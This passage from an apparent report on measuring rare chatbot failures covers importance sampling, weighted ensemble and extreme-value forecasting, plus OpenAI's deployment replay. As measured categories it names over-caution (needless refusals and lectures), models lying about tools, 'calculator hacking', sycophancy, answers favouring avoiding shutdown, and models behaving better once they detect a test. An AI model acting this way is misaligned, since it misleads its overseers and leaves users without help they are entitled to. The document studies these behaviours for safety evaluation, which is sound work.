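An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any single test. Suppose the original model has a fourth reply, telling the man to stop taking his medication, with a probability of 0.01%. This doubles the true elicitation probability to 0.02%. If the less safe version gives that reply only 0.001% of the time, the reply's weight is 10. In 999 tests out of 1,000, the fourth reply won't appear among the 100 replies, and the estimate will be about half the true value. In the remaining test, it will appear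 and raise the estimate to 10%, which is 500 times too high.

Long replies make this worse because a reply's weight is the product of one factor per word. If the original model is 5% more likely than the less safe version to choose each of 300 words, the weight is 1.05³⁰⁰, or more than two million. To limit this, the less safe version can write only the opening words and the original model the rest. After the switch, the two probabilities for each word are identical, so the weight stops changing. Another remedy is to blend some of the original model's probabilities into the less safe version's at every word, which also ensures that no possible reply has a *q* of zero.

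The ideal less safe version would write only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every reply would then have the same weight, equal to the elicitation probability, so a single reply would be enough to estimate it. Building this version would require already knowing that probability, so Angell and colleagues use a tenth of the requests to search for the settings that come closest.

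In their tests, the method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The researchers also tried it on harmless but leading questions, such as whether the model agrees that the traditional working day is outdated. Importance sampling estimated rates of sycophancy and made-up facts at least as accurately as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

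The saving is well established only for probabilities that direct sampling can also measure. The researchers compared their estimates with 10,000 direct replies per request and left out requests that produced no harmful replies in that sample. If one of the 10,000 replies is harmful, the true probability could be anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's elicitation probability at 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with any practical amount of direct sampling.

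### Other ways to reach rare replies

*Logit path extrapolation*, introduced in 2026, also uses a less safe version of the model, but blends it with the original in different proportions. The tester measures how often each blend fails and extends the trend to the original. In an invented example, a blend with 40% of the original model fails 30% of the time, one with 60% fails 3% of the time, and one with 80% fails 0.3% of the time. Each step cuts the rate to a tenth, so the forecast for the original is 0.03%.

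On the small open model Qwen 3 4B, the method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than direct sampling and did better than importance sampling. But the test only measured how well it separated prompts that produced at least one harmful reply in 100,000 from prompts that produced none, and a method could rank prompts correctly even if every probability it estimated were wrong by a factor of ten.

The extrapolation can be wrong if the two models give different kinds of bad reply. Suppose the original model agrees with the man about his neighbours in one reply per million and suggests confronting them in another ten per million. If the less safe version constantly agrees with him but never suggests a confrontation, the extrapolation will give about one bad reply per million, although the true figure is 11 per million. Sampling more replies won't fix this. Importance sampling has a similar weakness,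 because it can't count a kind of reply that the less safe version never writes.

A tester can avoid this problem by using only the original model and spending more effort on its most worrying drafts. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique scientists have used since the 1990s to simulate proteins. The model starts many replies at once and pauses at regular points. At each pause, a program groups the partial replies, copies those in small groups, drops some from large groups, and lets the model continue.

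Suppose there are 100 partial replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them have begun to flatter the user. The program turns these two into 50 copies that share their combined weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. It cuts the other 98 down to 50, which keep the combined weight of 0.98. If five of the flattering copies end up harmful and no other reply does, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%. Copying and cutting don't change the total weight of each group, so the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups.

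The method's accuracy still depends on how drafts are grouped. A harm score provides little information about the first few words of a reply, so the researchers group early drafts by the model's activations and switch to the harm score later. On a small model that writes children's stories, this made the method about twice as efficient as direct sampling for one prompt. With the harm score alone, it was less efficient than direct sampling.

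The researchers compared the method with importance sampling on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 replies for each and 10,000 direct replies as a reference:

| Harm | Rate in direct replies | Error, importance sampling | Error, weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31% | 14% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% |

In the first two cases, harmful replies are common enough that a tester could do without either method. A sample of 1,024 direct replies would contain about 27 harmful ones in the first case and 39 in the second. The toxic stories were much rarer, at about one in 80,000, but that reference rate was based on only about 13 of them. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 per 100,000, a range that includes the average estimates of both methods.

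Weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues estimated the rate of toxic stories, then relaxed the definition to cover almost seven times as many and estimated the rate again from the same samples. Importance sampling's error rose from 3% to 58%, while the better versions of weighted ensemble stayed within about 2%. Importance sampling draws its samples from a less safe version of the model, which may write the old kind of harm but hardly ever the new kind. Companies often revise their definitions of a bad reply in a mental health crisis, so reusing old samples would save them work.

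Another approach, *multilevel splitting*, replaces one very rare event with a series of less rare ones. If a case must pass five steps to become a failure, and a tenth of the cases pass each step, the probability of failure is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The tester can measure the fraction that pass each step with about a thousand samples. After each step, the program discards the cases that fell short, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. Parulekar and Liu apply the method to a model's activations instead of its text, because a program can change activations by tiny amounts, while text changes by at least a word at a time.

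*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) defines the problem of estimating how often a model that always picks the most likely next word will pick a particular word when given random prompts. Wu and Hilton proposed their approach as an alternative to adversarial training. One of their methods doesn't search for inputs that make the model fail. It splits the model's internal numbers for each prompt into two parts, then combines each first part with every second part, so 10,000 prompts yield 100 million combinations. This assumes that the two parts vary independently, and when they don't, the estimate can be far off.

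Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, look for rare texts by repeatedly rewriting one. Their program cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps either the new version or the old one according to a rule that favours the rare property. They combine runs with the rule set to different strengths to estimate how often the original model produces that property. They tested the method on a tiny story model, estimating how often it writes text that is very hard to read. The test is a useful demonstration of the mathematics, but it is far removed from a chatbot's conversations.

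### Which errors matter more

Researchers who compare these methods have to decide how heavily to penalise overestimates relative to underestimates. Suppose the true probability is one in a million, and one method estimates ten in a million while another estimates one in ten million. Squared error penalises the first method 100 times as much as the second, although an underestimate is more dangerous when people's lives are at stake. Comparing the logarithms of the probabilities penalises both errors equally, but is undefined if a method estimates zero.

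Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose the balance. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, it is

∫ (*t* − *q*) × (*t* + *ε*)^−*α* d*t*, from *t* = *q* to *t* = *p*,

where *ε* is a tiny constant. At *α* = 1.5, a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate cost about the same. At *α* = 2, the underestimate costs nearly five times as much.

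The choice of *α* can reverse the ranking of the methods. The researchers tested probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion on three models that are tiny by current standards, with one, two and four layers. With *α* = 1.5, multilevel splitting beat the recombination method on two of the models and roughly tied on the third. With *α* = 2, recombination won because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling over prompts often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest words. For crises, a developer should probably prefer a method that tends to overestimate, provided that its false alarms don't draw attention away from worse problems.

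### From one prompt to the worst of many

An elicitation probability applies to one exact wording of a prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested model. Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in 8 million chance of giving a harmful reply to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 28% chance for the worst rewording. In a separate check with 100 replies per prompt, the same model gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. Developers therefore need to know how elicitation probabilities vary across the prompts users will send.

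Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of many prompts from a much smaller test. They first convert each elicitation probability into a score:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*).

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 100 has −1.53, and 50% has 0.37. The researchers then rank the prompts by score. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of prompts that score above *ψ*. Among the highest scores, they expect

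log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*,

which is a straight line on a graph. This expectation comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The highest values from many different distributions behave in the same few ways, and a straight line is one of them. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts (the numbers are invented again). The worst has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the tenth worst has one of 0.01%, and the others in the top ten lie on a line between them. The tenth worst marks the top 1% of prompts and the worst marks roughly the top 0.1%, so *a* is about −8.0 and *b* about −22.4. To forecast the worst of 100,000 prompts, the developer sets *S* to 1/100,000, solves for *ψ* and converts the score back into a probability:

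| Number of prompts | Score of the worst | Its elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | test |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | test |
| 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% | forecast |

The worst prompt in the test produces a bad reply once in 1,000 attempts, and the worst of a million prompts is expected to produce one about once in 18 attempts.

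Researchers can use the same line to forecast how many prompts will exceed a chosen threshold, or the chance of at least one bad reply in the whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one bad reply.

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts about each, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Larger tests gave better forecasts, and the figure was 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were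 too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, or a key word in it. This takes only one pass through the model and no sampled replies, but it misses every other way of giving the same information. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku did use sampled replies, at least 100 for each of 10,000 prompts on each topic. Its forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. But the true values were larger in this experiment, which leaves less room for errors of many orders of magnitude.

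In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, the researchers generated about 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a business or medical assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by an average of five percentage points. The average error was 14 points in cases where no instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not. Developers most need forecasts in these cases.

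Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in forecasts of this kind, because the estimates cover every harmful reply, not just one sentence. They used the elicitation probabilities of 30% of their reworded requests to predict the highest probabilities among the rest, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of requests on new subjects would be harder.

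### When the forecast is too low

The forecast assumes that the test prompts come from the same mixture as the prompts after release, and that the line stays straight well beyond the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, checked the forecast on real messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

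They divide the error into parts. Some of it is chance, which affects every model in the same way and usually pushes the forecast up. This may help explain why only a third of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. Another part appears when the true tail is curved, and it can push the forecast up or down. The most dangerous part comes from a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test, so that the line is fitted only to ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 100 million triggers a failure, a test of a million will probably contain none, but ten billion messages will contain about 100.

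Crises cause this problem because a random test of ordinary size will usually contain none. Refining the line can't fix that, because scores on recipes and homework may contain no information about how the model responds to a manic user.

Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model until its worst failures fall on the line. On the toxic messages, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about three while barely changing the model. But the training requires examples of the rare prompts, so it can't replace a search for them.

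A developer who has such examples can fit the line to them alone. At a billion messages a day, a kind of message that makes up one in 10,000 accounts for 100,000 a day. Forecasting the worst of those from a targeted evaluation of 1,000 means extending the line by a factor of 100, which is well within the range that Jones and colleagues tested. Forecasting the worst of a year's worth would mean extending it by a factor of 36,500, which is beyond that range.

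### The judge's error rate as a floor

All these estimates depend on a judge's opinion of what is harmful. As with prevalence, false positives can far outnumber true positives when the rate is very small. Suppose one reply in 100,000 is bad, and the judge catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000. The measured rate is 10.8 per 100,000, almost eleven times the true rate. Collecting more replies won't bring the measured rate below about one in 10,000.

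The correction used earlier for prevalence also works here if the tester knows the judge's error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains how to estimate those rates from replies that people have labelled. But to show that the judge wrongly flags fewer than one good reply in 100,000, people would have to check about 300,000 good replies and find none that the judge had flagged.

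With importance sampling, one such mistake can make the estimate far too high. In the example about the neighbours, the safe reply has a weight of 2, so if the judge wrongly flags one of the 50 safe replies, the estimate rises from 0.01% to about 2%. When only a few dozen replies are flagged, a person can read them all, starting with those that have the largest weights. This removes the false positives, as long as the person can tell which replies are harmful.

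Reading the flagged replies doesn't reveal harm that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of multi-turn customer transactions that detected only about a fifth of the types of fault. If such a judge flagged faults in 10% of conversations, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%, depending on how many false alarms it raised. The paper's judge flagged no faults in one set of conversations, and no correction can recover the true rate from a count of zero.

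### Using these methods for crisis conversations

The basic finding should also apply to crisis conversations. A chatbot that responds well to a suicidal message once may not do so every time, and a developer can measure how often it fails by sampling more replies. But the published failure rates for crises are often high enough to measure directly. Anthropic's models gave a bad reply to about one in 70 to one in 140 clearly risky messages. A few thousand replies are enough to estimate such a rate. The more elaborate methods are useful for worse and rarer failures, such as describing a suicide method to someone who has asked for one.

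Repeated sampling is also inefficient for measuring the average failure rate. Suppose 1% of crisis messages have an elicitation probability of 50% and the rest never produce a bad reply, so the average is 0.5%. A tester who takes 100 replies to each of 100 messages has a 37% chance of missing all the dangerous ones and concluding that the model is safe. Taking one reply to each of 10,000 messages requires the same number of replies and would reveal about 50 failures. Taking many replies per message makes sense when a developer has only a few hundred real examples, or wants to know which of them are dangerous.

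The less safe version has to produce the kind of failure being measured. Most of the experiments used short requests that a model should refuse, so a version that refuses less often is a natural choice. Missing a veiled hint of suicide is a different kind of failure from not refusing a request. The sycophancy tests are closer to conversations involving delusions, but they covered only 20 leading questions and two small models.

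Long conversations are harder still. Angell and colleagues give a formula for them but did not test it. It multiplies the weights of all the chatbot's replies and uses a simulated user to write the other side. If each of 20 replies has a weight of either 2 or ½, the weight of the whole conversation could range from about a millionth to about a million, so a few conversations could determine the estimate. The result would also depend on how realistically the simulated user behaves. Models that reason before answering pose a similar problem, because the reasoning adds many words to each reply.

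Outside researchers can't use most of these methods on the leading chatbots, because importance sampling needs access to a model's internal workings. They could still sample replies repeatedly and fit the line to the results, but this would cost more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the access they need to test their own models.

Deciding which replies count as failures may be the hardest part. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI disagreed about a quarter of the time. They would presumably agree much more often about replies that describe a suicide method, so an estimated rate of one in 100,000 could be meaningful for those. For replies that are a little too warm towards a lonely user, the rate depends mostly on which clinician is grading.

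## Predicting failure rates before release by replaying real conversations

*Deployment simulation* estimates how often a model will give bad replies once it is released. It takes conversations that people recently had with an older model and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Hard test sets can't provide this estimate because they are designed to produce more failures than ordinary use, and an elicitation probability applies only to the prompts the tester chose.

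### How a replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Software picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and removes account details and other identifying information.
2. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest, including the old model's reply.
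3. The unreleased model reads what remains and writes a new reply.
4. An auditing program searches the new replies for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody has listed yet, and staff add any important ones to the list.
5. A judge labels each reply for every behaviour on the list. The share of replies that get a label is the forecast for that behaviour.
6. After the release, the same judge labels a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

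Suppose a man has written twenty messages to GPT-5.2 about neighbours who he thinks are spying on him, and the software picks the twentieth message to replay. GPT-5.4 reads the twenty messages and GPT-5.2's first nineteen replies, then writes the twentieth reply. If it agrees that the neighbours are spying on him, the judge counts one bad reply. Ten such replies in 200,000 replays would give a forecast of 5 per 100,000.

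The software samples individual messages, so a conversation with 200 user messages is 200 times as likely to be sampled from as a conversation with one. The sample therefore includes the late stages of long conversations. But the result is a rate per reply, which doesn't measure how many users get a bad reply.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 kinds of bad behaviour.

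The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after those models came out. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

Across the three models, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, such a forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

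The researchers also tested whether OpenAI's hard-case test sets, which covered nine of the behaviours, could predict the direction of change. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the hard cases 7 times (54%). Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard cases were about extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so that set could only predict no change. Without extremism, the gap narrows to 9 out of 10 for replay and 7 out of 10 for the hard cases. Only four of the 13 cases involved GPT-5.4, so most of this evidence is retrospective.

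An even simpler forecast is that the new model will behave exactly like the old one. The table compares this with replay for some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in bad replies per 100,000:

| Behaviour | Replay forecast | GPT-5.2's real rate | GPT-5.4's real rate | Replay's error | Error if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 1.7× | 1.5× |
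| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score on the measure the researchers had registered was slightly worse. It was most useful when behaviour changed a lot. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. For example, the rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and replay predicted the new rate almost exactly.

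For the three behaviours most relevant to crises, replay predicted rates less accurately than assuming they would not change. Chance may explain part of this. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replays, the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, the predicted rate for delusions and mania represents only about six bad replies. A count of six is compatible with a true rate from 1.1 to 6.5 per 100,000, which includes the actual rate of 5.2. The forecast for emotional reliance represents about 21 bad replies, and chance can't plausibly explain an error that large.

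The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real ChatGPT. They checked this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation should reproduce the real rates.

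### What a matching forecast leaves open

The same judge scores the replies for both the forecast and the outcome, so its mistakes can cancel out when the two are compared. If it wrongly flags 3 replies per 100,000 both before and after the release, the two rates will agree even though both are too high.

The rates for GPT-5.4 suggest a problem of this kind. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 30 of every 100,000 messages show possible emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Yet the judge found 32.1 bad replies per 100,000 for emotional reliance, which is more than the estimated number of such messages. For psychosis and mania, 5.2 bad replies to every 10 relevant messages would be a failure rate of about 50% on those messages. That is hard to believe of a model that scored 98.5% with adversarial simulated users.

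The gap may arise partly because the figures cover different periods and users, and because a chatbot can encourage dependence in someone who shows no sign of it. But false alarms could also account for much of the gap. Clinicians could check for them by reading all the flagged replies, since a rate of 5.2 per 100,000 means fewer than 40 in a sample of 700,000.

### The lowest rate a replay can measure

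OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 replays contain one bad reply on average, and 37% of such samples contain none.

Finding a behaviour that nobody has listed takes more examples. Williams and colleagues assume that their auditing program will detect any new behaviour that appears at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour is nearly certain to appear that often only if its true rate is at least about 0.003%, or 20 appearances on average. The evidence for their assumption is thin because it comes from a single, fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which the audit would have detected before GPT-5.1's release.

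If a failure occurs once in a million replies, ten million replays would contain ten failures on average, but the chance of seeing at least ten would be only 54%. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 15.7 million replays, and raising it to 99.5% requires 20 million.

OpenAI has enough conversations, since 20 million is 2% of one day's traffic at a billion messages a day. The difficulties are the cost of generating and judging 20 million replies, and the judge's accuracy. A judge that wrongly flags one good reply in 100,000 would raise 200 false alarms, ten times the number of real failures (20).

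### Whether models recognise a replay

A model may behave better than usual if it detects that it is being tested. The researchers checked how recognisable replays are by using GPT-5.2 to classify whole conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and 99% to 100% of those from traditional tests. The real conversations it misclassified mostly involved people doing schoolwork or trying out the model's abilities.

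The traditional tests in this comparison were coding tasks, maths and question-answering tests, and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming or cheating. None tested crisis conversations. OpenAI builds many of its other tests from real traffic, so this result doesn't show that models recognise those as tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the model doesn't realise it is being tested. That fits the GPT-5.2 results, but newer models may be harder to fool. In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Another model imitated the coding tools' responses, which may have revealed the test, and ordinary chats have fewer such clues.

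### Replay in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI estimated, by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations, that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would potentially break the harassment policy. The estimate covers the model alone, and OpenAI expected a lower rate in ChatGPT, where other safeguards can block a bad reply.

OpenAI warned of "significant biases" in its estimates. When it replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, the failure rates differed from those in the original conversations. Removing identifying details can also cause errors. In the replay, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor, but OpenAI suspected that removing these details was creating false positives.

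OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, forecasts 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with an earlier estimate of 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5. This difference doesn't show a sixfold improvement, because OpenAI never checked the GPT-5.5 estimate against real traffic, which is the comparison that makes the method worthwhile. OpenAI had changed the simulation too much for that check to be fair.

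To reduce the effect of bias, the July card compares one simulation with another. If replay misses a third of the bad replies from both models, the ratio between them is still correct. From this comparison, OpenAI forecast that bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop of roughly 40%, and that forbidden sexual content would rise by 40%. The company accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm for each category and did not correct for testing several, so one of these changes could be due to chance.

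The September card for GPT-6 Astra includes a replay of coding tasks, but its chat safety results come from hard prompts. The model safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, also uses hard prompts, along with tests for users under 18 and tests with images.

### Old conversations and new users

An older model shaped the earlier turns in a replay, as in any fixed transcript, so the new model may never face the delusions that its own replies would have encouraged. Williams and colleagues measured this effect by replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations and on GPT-5.4's own. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. That is reassuring for two closely related models, but a bigger change in personality could produce a bigger error.

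The new model also writes only one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. But most conversations don't gradually drift into delusion, so a method could miss every one that does and still forecast most rates well. Simulated users are better suited to finding these conversations.

Replaying a few thousand conversations, with a judge checking the responses for flattery, would probably have revealed that the April 2025 GPT-4o update was too flattering, though it would not have shown how a month of flattery affects someone like Allan Brooks.

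A news event, a new feature or the start of the school year can also change what people ask. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, though changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of that. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations, but even those can't show how people will use a feature that doesn't exist yet.

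The study left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data. Someone who wants to keep suicidal thoughts secret may well choose a Temporary Chat.

### Combining replay with targeted tests

A representative evaluation estimates how often users will get a bad reply, while a targeted evaluation estimates how the model behaves once a crisis has begun. In the earlier example, detecting that the failure rate has doubled from 5% to 10% takes a few hundred crisis conversations or millions of random messages. But calculating how many users are affected from a targeted evaluation also requires a separate estimate of how common crisis conversations are.

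In mental health tests with adversarial simulated users, the share of bad replies fell from 18% for GPT-5.5 to 0.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 95% drop. Replaying real conversations predicted a drop of only about 40%. Both results could be right, because the new model may have improved most in situations that real users rarely create.

Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling to find rarer failures. For crises, the new model would replay a larger share of the conversations that a filter flags.

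Take the earlier example of 10 million messages, 1,000 of them relevant, with 900 of the relevant ones among the 100,000 that score highest. The developer replays all 100,000 high-scoring messages and a random 100,000 of the other 9.9 million. If the model mishandles 5% of relevant messages, the high-scoring group produces about 45 bad replies and the other group usually produces none. The estimate is then

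0.01 × 45/100,000 + 0.99 × 0/100,000 = 4.5 per million.

The true rate is 5 per million. A uniform replay of the same size would find about one bad reply. The same experiment also measures the failure rate among relevant messages, which is 5% (45 of 900). About one time in twenty, the low-scoring group contains a failure, which raises the estimate to about 14 per million.

The filter runs before the new model replies, so it can't flag ordinary chats in which the model will show a new fault. The requests that led to calculator hacking, for example, would have looked like any others. A developer therefore still needs a uniform sample. The developer could also replay each relevant message many times and use extreme-value forecasts to estimate the worst cases.

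### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers, who can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5 models. The predicted failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would behave worse were correct 64% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

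Some predictions were much further off than the average. In a longer analysis with five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were much larger for behaviours that involve tools or long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

Outsiders also can't see a model's private reasoning, which helps a judge decide whether the model knew it was saying something false. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average error for deception and similar behaviours rose from 2.5× to 3.1× without the reasoning, but this difference could be due to chance.

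Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had scores from Anthropic's Petri, the two rankings were almost identical. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have scored other OpenAI models too highly. A second judge, also from OpenAI, gave nearly the same ranking.

Such a ranking is a poor measure of how models handle crises, since two models could tie overall but respond very differently to a manic user. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a particular kind of crisis, the test would contain about one example, while 3% of the WildChat sample consists of a single greeting.

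Outsiders also depend on OpenAI to know how far to trust predictions from WildChat, because only the company can compare them with its real traffic. Nobody has shown that the same error factors apply to Claude or Gemini. Sheahan and Carroll call for newer public collections with longer conversations and more tool use, and for companies to check these collections against private data.

More public data would help least with crises, since few people will publish the conversations in which they were most vulnerable. A company could instead run an outside group's judge on its own replays and publish only the totals. The conversations would stay private, and clinicians who don't work for the company could decide what counts as a bad reply.

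## Repairing a rare failure without spoiling ordinary conversations

A developer may need several attempts to fix a rare failure, because training that changes the chatbot's reply to one user in crisis can also change its replies to 9,999 others. The main worry is *over-caution*, which means refusing, lecturing or redirecting users whose conversations carry no real risk.

### When over-caution outweighs the repair

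Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has a million conversations, 100 of them with users in crisis, and mishandles 50 of those 100. A repair cuts the 50 failures to 10, so 40 users get a better reply. If the repair also makes the chatbot needlessly cautious in 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, 9,999 users get a worse reply, or about 250 for each user helped.

The repair still does more good than harm if the average mishandled crisis is more than 250 times as harmful as the average needless warning. That is easy to believe, since a bad reply to a suicidal user can contribute to a death, while a helpline number under a recipe wastes a few seconds.

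If *p* is the prevalence of the rare conversations, *f* the fall in their failure rate and *c* the rise in over-caution everywhere else, the break-even ratio is

(1 − *p*) × *c* / (*p* × *f*).

| Fall in crisis failures | Rise in over-caution | Crisis conversations fixed, per million | Ordinary conversations spoiled, per million | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 10% | 0.01 points | 40 | 100 | 2.5 |
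| 50% to 10% | 0.1 points | 40 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 50% to 10% | 1 point | 40 | 9,999 | 250 |
| 10% to 5% | 1 point | 5 | 9,999 | 2,000 |

A second repair is harder to justify than the first, because fewer failures remain to fix and its side effects may be just as large.

In practice, over-caution falls mostly on conversations that resemble a crisis, such as those with novelists, nurses and grieving people. If 10,000 of the million conversations sound like a crisis and the repair spoils a tenth of them, it spoils 1,000 conversations instead of 9,999. But some of these users are vulnerable, so a needless warning may do more than waste a few seconds of their time. *Position* (2025), a paper on over-cautious health advice, argues that such replies can harm people with OCD or anxiety. For example, someone with health anxiety who asks about a headache and gets a list of emergencies may spend the night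 checking for symptoms. The paper's evidence is limited to a small set of questions and a qualitative reading of the answers.

### Adding training examples

The most direct repair is to train the model on more examples of good replies. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured both the benefit and the side effect of doing this. They trained small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions, plus 100 to 2,000 harmful ones paired with safe replies, mostly refusals. Without these safety examples, one model gave unsafe replies to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked. Adding a few hundred of them, about 3% of the training data, was enough to make its replies substantially less harmful.

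After training with 2,000 safety examples, or 9% of the data, the model gave needlessly cautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill weeds. But its scores on three standard benchmarks were within 0.4 points of the original model's, so a developer who checked only those would have concluded that the extra safety training had done no harm.

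The likely reason is that safety examples with alarming words nearly always ended in a refusal, so the model learned to react to the words themselves. A developer can counter this by adding harmless messages that resemble the dangerous ones, each with a helpful reply. For every conversation with a manic user who plans to end world hunger, the training data might include one with a user who is excited about a new job. In one of their tests, Bianchi and colleagues paired each dangerous instruction with a similar safe one.

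The form of the training examples also mattered. Models trained on examples of harmful questions still obeyed harmful instructions more often than models trained on examples of such instructions. A developer who trains a chatbot on conversations with users who say they want to die therefore can't assume that it will respond well to a user who asks for help with a farewell note.

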